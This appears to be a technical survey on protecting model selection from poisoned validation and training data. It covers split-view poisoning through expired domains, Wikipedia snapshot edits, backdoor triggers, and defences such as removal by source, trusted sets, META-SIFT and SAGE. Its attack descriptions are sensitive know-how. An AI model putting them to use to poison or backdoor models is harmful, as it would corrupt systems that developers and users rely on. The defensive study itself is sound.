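*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in training. An attacker who compromises the system that certifies training runs can issue a valid certificate for a poisoned run. Outsiders can't detect this by repeating the training, because even repeating an unpoisoned run produces a slightly different model. Selection is easier to audit because a client with a signed copy of the validation set and access to the candidate models can score them again, and should get the same result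 unless candidates are almost tied.

### Datasets distributed as lists of links

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and users download the images themselves. Maintainers distribute them this way because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. The images a user downloads may differ from those the maintainer saw when compiling the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve any image from its old addresses. The labels in the list don't change, so the new owner can serve a picture of a dog from an address labeled "cat".

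Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets in 2022. An attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each for $1,000. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

If a developer drew a validation set at random from the most exposed dataset, an attacker with $1,000 would control about 0.79% of it. The regret would be at most 2*k*/*n*, or about 1.6 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse a close choice. If the published list shows which images are for validation, the attacker can spend the whole $1,000 on domains that host those images and may control a larger share.

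The main defence is for the maintainer to publish a hash of each image so that the download program can discard images that don't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, a website that resizes or recompresses an image also changes its hash, so the check discards some harmless images. Developers who download the images at different times may then compare candidates on different examples. Since a validation set is usually small, a developer can avoid this by downloading it once, inspecting it, and keeping a signed copy where copyright and privacy rules allow.

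A hash can't reveal malicious content that was added before the maintainer computed the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot. Moderators may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the snapshot. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Carlini and colleagues propose collecting pages in a random order, or delaying publication until moderators have time to review recent edits.

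### Removing data by source

An attacker who controls only a few devices or accounts can insert bad examples only through them. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used this fact to clean training data in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They built on Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which leaves out a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. RONI must train at least one model for each example, and a single example's effect is often too small to measure. Baracaldo and colleagues instead test all the examples from a source together.

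The first version of their method needs a trusted set, whose examples the developer has verified:

1. Group the untrusted training data by source, such as device, account or location.
2. For each source, train one model on all the untrusted data still in use and another on the same data without that source.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, remove the source permanently.

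The second version is for developers with no trusted data, so the attacker may have poisoned the evaluation data too:

1. Randomly assign half of each source's examples to training and half to evaluation.
2. For each source, train one model with its training examples and one without them.
3. Compare the two models on the evaluation data, leaving out the examples from the source under test.
4. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, remove the source from both the training data and the evaluation data.

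These steps are a better guide to implementing the second version than the pseudocode in the 2017 paper. The last line of that pseudocode, taken literally, keeps the suspect's evaluation examples and deletes everyone else's.

Baracaldo and colleagues ran a small simulation to show why examples from the suspect source must be removed from the evaluation data. Each of 200 legitimate examples was a number *x* with a label of 0 or 1, and the best rule was to predict 1 whenever *x* was above 0. A compromised source added examples at *x* = 10 and *x* = 1, all labelled 0. The researchers put half of the examples in the training set and half in the evaluation set, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that here predicts 1 when *x* is above some boundary.

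| Poison removed from | Boundary | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 2.84 | 82% |
| Training set only | −0.20 | 78% |
| Both sets | −0.20 | 93% |

The poison raised the boundary to 2.84, so the model predicted 0 for the bad evaluation examples at *x* = 1, which matched their false labels. Removing the poison from the training set moved the boundary close to its correct position. The improved model predicted 1 for those examples, which counted as mistakes. Measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the test missed the poisoned source. When the source's examples were also removed from the evaluation set, accuracy was 93% and the test identified the source.

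The rise from 82% to 93% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different evaluation sets. Given the paper's stated total of 240 examples, the figures imply that the poisoned model would score about 88% on the reduced set. The simulation is also a small example of model selection on poisoned validation data, since a developer comparing the two models on the full evaluation set would choose the one that scored 82% over the one that scored 78%, and give up about five percentage points of real accuracy.

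### How well removal by source works

The main experiments tested the version with a trusted set on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. In one experiment, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied artificial data, and the poison lowered accuracy by about 20% on average. Removal by source needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to removing exactly the poisoned examples. An improved version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets. In another experiment, on images of handwritten 4s and 0s, removal by source helped greatly with 90 trusted examples, while RONI needed at least 120 to help at all.

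The method assumes that most sources are honest. To see what happens when they aren't, Baracaldo and colleagues increased the share of compromised devices. The table shows the average accuracy in percent when each device supplied 50 examples. "Perfect detection" means training only on legitimate examples.

| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Removal by source | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
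| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

Removal by source was worse than doing nothing when 10% of devices were compromised. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that wrongly removing an honest device does a lot of damage because it discards many good examples. When half the devices were compromised, removal by source did far better than the alternatives in some tests, but it brought no improvement with 100 examples per device.

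The 2018 paper added a calibration step to reduce wrongful removals. The developer repeatedly trains models with and without a group of trusted examples to measure how much leaving out legitimate data changes accuracy. The developer then removes a source only if leaving it out raises accuracy by more than the average of these changes plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted examples, the calibrated method generally improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

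The version without trusted data is much weaker. On the digit images, it helped when fewer than 25% of the devices were compromised, but at 25% it was no better than having no defence. In all these experiments, each device supplied either only good examples or only bad ones. An attacker who mixes the two in the same account might be harder to detect.

### Cost, collusion and rare data

Testing by source requires training far fewer models than RONI. With 100 accounts that each supply 50 examples, it takes about 100 retrainings, while RONI takes at least 5,000. The number of retrainings still grows with the number of sources, and a single source among thousands may have no measurable effect. For such cases, Baracaldo and colleagues propose testing each source alongside 10 to 20 others chosen at random, and repeating this several times. An attacker can make each source's effect harder to measure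 by opening many accounts and submitting a small amount of poisoned data from each.

Sources can also collude when there is no trusted set. In a simulation from the 2018 paper, source A moved the boundary with false examples at *x* = 5, and source B added false examples at *x* = 2.5. When the researchers tested A, they left its examples out of the evaluation data, but B's remained. The model scored 89% when trained with A and 78% without it, so A appeared harmless. B can make an honest source look harmful in a similar way.

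In the simulation, B itself still failed the test. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the remaining sources whenever one fails and reconsidering those already removed. The number of retrainings grows with the square of the number of sources, so 100 sources could require about 10,000 retrainings. They suggest starting with the sources whose examples lie closest to the boundary, since these are the most likely to mask others.

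The test can also remove honest sources whose data are unusual. Suppose one hospital supplies all the scans of children and the others supply scans of adults. A model trained without that hospital's scans may do slightly better on adults, and if the trusted set contains no children, the test will remove the hospital. The version without trusted data makes this problem worse because it leaves out the hospital's own evaluation examples, the only ones that could show the value of its training data. Carlini and colleagues also warn that removing some sources and keeping others can lower a dataset's quality even as it improves security.

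### Testing the suppliers of a validation set

No one appears to have tested removal by source on a validation set used to compare finished models. It would take much less computation there, because the candidates are already trained and the developer only has to recount their correct answers with each supplier's data left out.

Suppose five suppliers each provide 200 validation examples. Candidate A beats candidate B by five correct answers on each of four suppliers' examples, and B beats A by 30 on the fifth's. B leads by ten overall, but A would lead by 20 without the fifth supplier. The choice depends on that supplier, so its examples are the ones to check by hand. They may be poisoned, or B may really be better on them, for instance because they are the only photographs taken at night.

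Suppliers who collude can defeat this check too. If B leads by 20 on the examples from each of two dishonest suppliers, and A leads by five on those from each of the other three, B leads by 25 overall. B still leads by five if the developer removes one dishonest supplier, and A leads only if the developer removes both. The developer should therefore also try removing pairs of suppliers, and larger groups if the suppliers might be connected.

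## Keeping a trusted validation set

Tests for bad suppliers work best when the developer has some examples whose labels are certain. With enough of these, the developer can also choose the model by scoring every candidate on this trusted set alone. An attacker who can't alter the trusted set can't change those scores. But verifying examples takes time, so trusted sets tend to be small, which makes their scores imprecise.

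### How to build one

1. Collect the inputs independently of the people who supply the training data. A hospital, for example, can take scans from its own machines in the period just before selection.
2. Choose examples at random from the cases the model will face. Picking only clear ones would make every candidate look good.
3. Ask at least three people to label each example without seeing each other's answers or any candidate's prediction.
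4. Send disagreements to an expert. Discarding them would remove the hardest cases, which are often the ones that separate good candidates.
5. Collect extra examples of rare but important cases, and weight them by how often they occur in practice.
6. Hash and sign the finished set, and keep its contents secret from suppliers.

Having several people label each example reduces mistakes quickly if they err independently. On a yes-or-no question, if each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority vote of five 0.9%. Two of three labellers can decide any label if they collude, so the developer should use people it can identify and assign them to examples at random.

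The fifth step matters because a random sample contains few rare cases. If 1% of photographs are taken at night, 1,000 random ones will include about ten, and each mistake will change the measured error rate at night by about ten percentage points. The developer could reserve 200 of the 1,000 places for night photographs and give them a combined weight of 1% in the overall error rate. This makes the overall error rate slightly less precise but gives a usable estimate for night photographs.

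### Why a random split does not qualify

Developers usually make a validation set by splitting off part of their data at random. This stops a supplier from concentrating its examples there, but it leaves the poisoning rate unchanged. The validation set then contains the same kind of poison as the training set, so a model that has learned the poison can score well.

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another, and the developer normally has only the current task's data. The paper's main experiments divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten classes each. The attacker controlled one task and applied standard corruptions such as blur to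 its images, leaving the labels correct. The table shows accuracy on clean test images from the fourth task, measured just after the network had trained on that task.

| Corruption of the fourth task's images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| One corruption, all classes | 64.4% |
| One corruption, half the classes | 52.2% |
| Five corruptions, spread over all classes | 37.1% |

Accuracy on a validation set split from the same poisoned task still looked reasonable, and was much higher than on the clean images. Without an attack, the two scores were almost the same. The developer also could not know what accuracy to expect on a new task, so a moderately low score would not have raised suspicion. Pawlak and colleagues did not compare candidate models, but a developer who did so on such a split would probably favour those that had adapted best to the corrupted images.

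They also built a detector that measures how much training on a task changes the network's internal activity and compares this with the change caused by an early task assumed to be clean. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% when the attacker corrupted all classes and 86.2% when the attacker corrupted half. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%, because 92% of the test tasks were clean. Their detector caught 80% of the attacks in the first case and 60% in the second, but it also raised false alarms and needed one trustworthy task to set its threshold.

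Bad validation labels can make model selection useless even without an attacker. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied language models trained on weak labels, which simple rules or other cheap sources assign automatically. On eight English datasets, they chose hyperparameters using a clean validation set, using a weakly labelled one, or at random. With the clean set, every training method produced models more accurate than the weak labels. Selection on the weakly labelled set did no better than random choice.

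### How large it needs to be

Even on clean examples, a candidate's measured error rate differs from its true error rate by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random numbers, limits how often the difference is large. For one candidate and *n* random examples:

Probability of a difference of *t* or more ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²)

With *M* candidates, the probability that at least one score is off by this much is at most *M* times as large. Setting that total equal to a small number *d* and solving for *t* gives

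*t* = √(ln(2*M*/*d*) / (2*n*))

With probability at least 1 − *d*, every measured error rate is then within *t* of the true one, so the regret on new data is at most 2*t*, by the same reasoning as for the 2*k*/*n* limit.

With *M* = 180, the number of networks in MOSHI's largest grid, and *d* = 0.05, a trusted set of 1,000 examples gives a *t* of 6.7 percentage points and a regret bound of 13.3 points. For an untrusted set of 10,000, chance contributes only 4.2 points to the bound. If an attacker has replaced 1% of that set, the 2*k*/*n* limit adds 2 points, for a total of 6.2, so the larger set still has the better guarantee. The two guarantees are equal when the attacker has replaced about 4.6% of the larger set, because 4.2 + 2 × 4.6 is about 13.3.

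The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of trusted set. The last column shows the poisoning rate above which the trusted set has a better guarantee than 10,000 untrusted examples.

| Trusted examples | Maximum regret (points) | Trusted set better above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.1 | 19.0% |
| 500 | 18.8 | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 13.3 | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 9.4 | 2.6% |
| 5,000 | 6.0 | 0.9% |

Halving the maximum regret takes four times as many examples. The number of candidates matters much less. With 1,000 examples, comparing ten candidates instead of 180 lowers the maximum regret only from 13.3 points to 10.9.

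These are worst-case limits, and the expected loss is usually far smaller. Suppose candidate A is right on 92% of new cases and B on 90%, with only A right on 4% and only B right on 2%. On 1,000 clean examples, A will lead by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. B will come out ahead about 0.5% of the time, so the expected regret is about 0.01 percentage points, compared with a guarantee of 9.4 points for two candidates. Results in real experiments are also better than the guarantee. In most of the tests by Zhu and colleagues, adding clean validation examples helped little after about 30 per class. That is 60 examples in a two-class task, for which the guarantee with 180 candidates would be 54 points, too loose to be useful.

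The poisoning term is less pessimistic than the chance term, because a capable attacker will try to cause the worst case. On 10,000 untrusted examples, A would lead B by about 200. An attacker who knew both models' predictions could replace 150 examples, or 1.5%, and almost certainly put B ahead. Selection on the 1,000 trusted examples would still pick A more than 99% of the time. When two models are this close, a small trusted set is the better choice at poisoning rates well below 4.6%. If the only errors are a few random mistakes, the larger set will usually be more accurate.

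### What it gains when the training data are poisoned

A trusted validation set can also limit the damage from poisoned training data, because the developer can use it to find training settings that resist the poison. The best evidence concerns regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters during training. A strong penalty stops a few bad examples from changing the model much, but it also makes the model learn less from good ones, so the developer has to balance the two when choosing its strength.

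Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, treated this choice as a contest. The attacker could alter part of the training set, and knew the trusted validation set but couldn't change it. Each round had three steps:

1. Train the model on the partly poisoned training set and measure its loss on the trusted set.
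2. Calculate how small changes to the poisoned examples and to the penalty would affect that loss.
3. Adjust the poisoned examples to increase the loss, and the penalty to reduce it.

They trained logistic regression models to distinguish handwritten 0s from 8s, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish. Each task had 171 trusted examples and 512 training examples, up to 16.6% of which the attacker controlled. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* extended the work to 5,000 training examples, with up to 35% poisoned. Its tasks were to distinguish 0s from 8s and trousers from pullovers, with 500 trusted examples each, and aeroplanes from frogs, with 1,000. It tested both logistic regression and small neural networks, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random splits.

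The results for logistic regression had the same pattern in both papers.

| Strength of the penalty | Error without poison | Error with heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or very weak | Low | Rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Very strong, fixed | High | Rises slightly or moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set during the attack | Low | Rises moderately, to about the level of the strong penalty |

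Results for neural networks were similar, though the researchers did not test them with a penalty tuned on clean data. An earlier version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), reports only one error rate for a network that distinguished dogs from fish, 12% with a very weak fixed penalty and 16.6% of the training data poisoned. With the learned penalty, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the data were poisoned.

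A penalty tuned on clean data failed because the best penalty strength depends on the amount of poison. The learned strength increased as the attacker added bad examples, then levelled off. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore advise developers to retune regularly when their training data come from untrusted sources. Ordinary cross-validation wouldn't work here, because its validation folds would contain poison too.

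A larger trusted set did not always help. With the learned penalty, smaller validation sets gave lower test error on the digits and the clothes, but higher error on the aeroplanes and frogs. This is probably because the attacker used the same set to design the poison, and poison fitted to the peculiarities of a small set did less harm on new examples. An attacker who had never seen the trusted set could not fit the poison to it, which is a good reason to keep the set secret.

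These experiments covered only two-class tasks, small models, and attacks meant to raise the overall error. They also included no comparison with a poisoned validation set, so they show the benefit of adjusting the penalty on trusted data, but not how much worse the results would have been with an untrusted set.

### Verification and drift

Most of the work is labelling. If three people each spend a minute on every example, 1,000 examples take 50 hours. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 2 points among 180 candidates would take about 44,400 examples and 2,200 hours. Most developers will have to accept a weaker guarantee and rely on the expected loss being much smaller than the guaranteed maximum.

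A trusted set also becomes outdated as the data change, for example when new products appear, cameras improve, or people write about different things. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) discusses studies that collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, even though the new sets followed the original collection process. Differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall. The ranking of the models stayed the same, which is what matters for selection. Larger changes could alter the ranking too, for example if one candidate had learned from recent data and another had not.

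The developer can replace part of the set at regular intervals, such as a fifth every three months. The new examples need the same checks as the old ones, because an attacker could otherwise poison the set gradually through its updates. The developer should also compare candidate models on the same version of the set, since a newer version may be harder.

### Wear from repeated use

The Hoeffding calculation assumes that the developer fixed all the candidates before scoring any of them. In practice, developers look at the scores and then design new candidates, so a trusted set can become less reliable with reuse, just as a test set does.

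In an extreme case, someone submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on that set, but the method does no better than chance on new questions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that such an attack can inflate accuracy by on the order of √(*i*/*N*), where *i* is the number of models scored so far and *N* is the size of the set. Ignoring constant factors, scoring 100 models on 1,000 examples could lead to an error of about 32 percentage points, compared with about 7 if all 100 models were fixed in advance.

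Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence called the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The developer never sees the held-out examples and can query them only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, the program compares the averages on the training set and the held-out set. If they are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. It gives only a limited number of these noisy answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size.

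Thresholdout is a poor fit for comparing neural networks. They often get nearly all their training examples right, so their training and holdout averages would usually differ, and each comparison would use up part of the allowance. If the training data are poisoned, the training average is also misleading.

The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) needs no training average. It reports a new score only if a candidate beats the previous best by a clear margin. If the margin is one percentage point and the best accuracy so far is 92%, a candidate with 92.4% gets "92%" again, while one with 93.4% gets a new, rounded score. Developers therefore learn much less about the validation set from small changes to a model. Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for this method and found that it worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. It protects against overfitting to the validation set, but not against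 bad examples already in the set.

Later tests suggest that ordinary reuse does much less harm than the extreme case. Although researchers have reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the best models also did well on newly collected images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). A study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

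Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks to measure how much choosing a model on the test set inflates its score. In each run, they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but often by less than the variation between random data splits. When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking hardly changed. However, they drew the settings independently, so the experiment did not cover the case where a developer designs each candidate in response to earlier scores. Reusing the test set is also riskier when some models are tuned on it more than others. They cite a 2026 study in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of leaderboards that compare predictions of drug properties.

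Small datasets are more of a concern. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven large tuning studies, looking for runs in which the final choice did worse on test data than a setting that had ranked first on validation data earlier in the run. Excluding runs where tuning had almost nothing to gain, about 60% showed no such loss, while in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. The problem was almost absent from one study but affected more than half the runs in two others. It is a particular risk when data are scarce, as they usually are in a trusted set.

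A simple precaution is to divide the trusted examples into two parts, using one for everyday comparisons and saving the other for final decisions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark rounds and turning the old test set into a validation set after each round. The same rotation works for a trusted set, though each replacement requires more labelling. By logging every query, a team could tell when to retire a part.

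### Whether to train on the clean data instead

Clean examples could be more useful for training than for validation. Zhu and colleagues compared two approaches. The first used an advanced method to train a model on many weakly labelled examples, and used the clean ones only to select settings. The second trained directly on only the clean examples. With fewer than five clean examples per class, the first approach was better. With 10 to 20 per class, direct training matched or beat it in most text classification tasks. For finding names in text, direct training needed 50 clean sentences on one dataset and 400 on another to do so.

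They also tried using the clean examples twice, first to select a model trained on weak labels and then to train that model further. After this extra step, the simplest training method did as well as the advanced ones. On six of the eight datasets, with 50 clean examples per class, this combination was less than 1% better than training on the clean examples alone. Research on tuning also supports the objection. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lévesque of support vector machines on 118 datasets, in which holding out an additional set for the final selection made the models worse.

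Developers still need an independent check despite these results. Direct training avoided selection by using one fixed set of hyperparameters, which worked because the researchers started from a strong English language model. They warn that it may work less well in languages without one. Their weak labels also came mostly from simple rules, with no attacker trying to promote a particular model. They could tell that direct training was better only because they had 500 to 23,000 clean test examples per dataset. A developer who trains on every trusted example has none left to make that comparison.

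One compromise is to cross-validate within the trusted set. With 1,000 trusted examples and five rounds, the developer trains each candidate on the untrusted data plus 800 trusted examples and scores it on the other 200, a different 200 each round. All the scores come from verified examples that the model hasn't seen, and the final model can train on all 1,000. This takes five times as much training, and the Hoeffding guarantee no longer applies directly because the five models share most of their data. The method also has no published test against an attacker. An attacker could still influence the candidates through the untrusted training data, but couldn't change the labels used to score them.

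## Extracting a clean subset when no source is trusted

Sometimes a developer can't build a trusted set because all the available data come from the web, a vendor or anonymous contributors. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced videos, where getting clean data would mean monitoring how people film and upload them. It adds that companies may be reluctant to supply clean data to the firms that build their models. In these cases, the developer can look for a subset of the suspect data that contains no poison. Researchers have built several methods for finding one, including META-SIFT and SAGE, but they built them to protect training, and nobody appears to have tested them for choosing among finished models.

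### How pure the subset must be

Many defences of training data need a small set of clean examples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these defences with a few poisoned examples in that set. Four of the five defend against backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training data teach a model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square.

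| Defence | Measure | Bad examples | Pure set | Impure set | No defence or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images found | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | Chance of ranking a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one | 10 in 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after removing the backdoor | 30 in 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
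| I-BAU | Attack success after removing the backdoor | 8 in 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on partly wrong labels | 20 in 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% of poison, but only the I-BAU test used so little. MW-Net tolerated far more, and still did much better than no defence when a fifth of its supposedly clean set was bad.

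Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are sensitive to poisoned images in the supposedly clean set because they retrain the model on it. They add a reconstructed trigger to some of the images and keep the correct labels, which is meant to remove the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Any poisoned image in the set trains that link back in. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, which may be why fewer poisoned images were enough to defeat it.

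A newer defence, *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. It repairs backdoored models that match images with text, using 20,000 clean images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. When every image was clean, the attack succeeded 0.82% of the time after the repair. One poisoned image raised this to 19.03%, two to 68.68% and twenty to 98.80%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 60% and 61%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the failure.

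Model selection by accuracy should be much less sensitive to bad examples. The 2*k*/*n* limit caps regret at 2 percentage points for one bad example in 100, and at 1.6 points for 8 in 1,000. Near-perfect purity is essential only if the developer selects by an unbounded loss, such as log loss.

### Inspection by people

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can pick out the clean examples. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of each dataset with a different attack. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset, so each expert saw only one. The experts judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

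| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Images only | 5 | over 86% |

The experts did little better than chance when the labels were still correct, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisoned ones. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If that rate applied to every attack, inspection would reduce the poisoning rate from 10% to about 1% when the attacker changed only labels, but only to about 9.5% when the attacker changed only images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and people might notice more in larger ones.

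This suggests that, for model selection, inspection would work well against relabelled examples and obviously artificial ones like MOSHI's. It would probably fail against an attacker who subtly altered correctly labelled images so that only the best candidate misclassified them.

Existing automatic methods did not reliably find clean data either. Zeng and colleagues adapted five outlier detectors to choose the 1,000 least suspicious images from CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. Many of the selections were worse than random ones. In the worst case, one method chose only poisoned images from the attacked class, although 90% of that class was clean.

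### How META-SIFT works

META-SIFT assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisoned ones, since their labels or contents don't fit what it has learned. It therefore tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If most of the data are clean, the part used for training should be clean too.

There are too many possible splits to train a model on each one. META-SIFT instead gives each example a weight *w* between 0 and 1, where 1 puts the example entirely in the training part and 0 puts it entirely in the other part. The classifier learns by minimising the sum of *w* × loss over all examples, while the weights change to maximise the sum of (1 − *w*) × loss. A small neural network with about 100 nodes calculates each weight from the example's loss, so META-SIFT only has to adjust that network instead of tens of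 thousands of separate weights.

The full procedure approximates this optimisation in two passes over the data:

1. Train the classifier for one pass on the whole dataset, with every weight set to 1.
2. Take a small batch of examples and calculate how the classifier would change if it trained on them with their current weights.
3. Adjust the weighting network to increase the changed classifier's loss on low-weight examples. To save time, use only some of the classifier's layers in this calculation.
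4. Train the classifier on the batch with the new weights, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch until the second pass is complete.
5. Run steps 1 to 4 five times with different random seeds, which gives five pairs of classifier and weighting network.
6. For each pair, make a copy of the dataset with every image randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. Calculate the weights on these copies and average each image's five weights.
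7. Select the images with the highest average weights in each class.

The weights start high, and stopping after the second pass leaves most of them high. A longer run could give low weights to most of the clean data, because nothing else limits the size of the low-weight part. The random changes in step 6 help because they tend to alter predictions for clean images less than predictions for poisoned ones. In a test on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT could select about 5,200 images before including a poisoned one, but only 280 without the random changes.

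### How well it works

Zeng and colleagues tested META-SIFT against up to 12 attacks on each of several image datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The attacks poisoned 10% to 33% of one class, or 20% of the whole dataset. META-SIFT selected 1,000 images in each test, and none was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it also selected no poisoned images when the poisoning rate was as low as 1% of the attacked class or as high as 40%.

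The method fails at a poisoning rate of 50%, where about 12% to 32% of the images it selected from the affected classes were poisoned. The developer must also decide how many images to select without knowing at what point the selection will start to include poisoned ones. On the traffic signs, about 10% of the dataset was safe to select under one attack that changed labels, but precision began to fall at about 5% under an attack that changed only images. Zeng and colleagues consider 5% a safe size in general.

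Running the five pairs took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10. Three of the five outlier detectors first needed a fully trained model, and the training alone took 5,411 seconds. However, META-SIFT needs a lot of memory because it keeps several altered copies of the dataset.

Zeng and colleagues also tested META-SIFT against two attacks by someone who knew the method and had all the data. In the first, the attacker altered the poisoned images until a model trained on clean data had almost no loss on them. In the second, the attacker ran META-SIFT and altered the poisoned images until its five pairs gave them high weights. These pairs then selected only poisoned images from the attacked class. But the defender trains new pairs on the altered data, and the new pairs selected no poisoned images in either test. The alterations also reduced the success rate of one of the three original attacks from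 100% to under 10%, so stopping that attack is little evidence that META-SIFT works. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could succeed.

META-SIFT did less well in later tests. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it where the developer retrains only the last few layers of a network that someone else trained. It let through poisoned images from simple backdoor attacks that it had handled perfectly in the original tests. The paper's own method selects 1% of each class in two steps. It first groups the images by the network's internal activity at each of several layers and keeps those that are in the largest group at every layer. It then ranks these by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. The selection contained no poison in 212 of 225 tests. A further procedure expanded it to a fifth of the dataset, with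 under 0.4% of the selected images poisoned.

A typical validation set is a harder case for META-SIFT. The smallest dataset in its tests had about 12,000 images, more than many validation sets, and a safe 5% of 10,000 validation examples is only 500. By the earlier calculation for 180 candidates, 500 clean examples give a better guarantee than 10,000 untrusted ones only if more than 7.3% of the larger set is bad. META-SIFT is therefore worth considering only when poisoning is heavy but affects well under half the data. Even then, the calculation wrongly assumes that the 500 are a random sample of the clean examples.

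### SAGE

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few examples that an expert has verified, including some confirmed as poisoned. A set of clean examples can only show that something is unusual, while a poisoned example shows what to look for. The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on a separate dataset to turn images into lists of numbers, called feature vectors, so that images of the same class have similar vectors.
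2. Verify a small sample of the suspect data. The standard test used 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.
3. Compare each remaining image with all the verified ones. The similarity *s* of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. Calculate the image's poison score, and remove the image if the score is 0.5 or more.

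The poison score is the verified poisoned images' share of the total similarity weight:

Score = (sum of e^(*τs*) over verified poisoned images) ÷ (sum of e^(*τs*) over all verified images)

The number *τ*, learned in the first step, controls how much the closest matches count. Suppose *τ* is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the 20 clean images and 0.6 to each of the two poisoned ones. Its score is 807/1,209, or 0.67, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned images were 0.5, the score would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep it. SAGE never trains on the 22 verified images, so it can't overfit to them.

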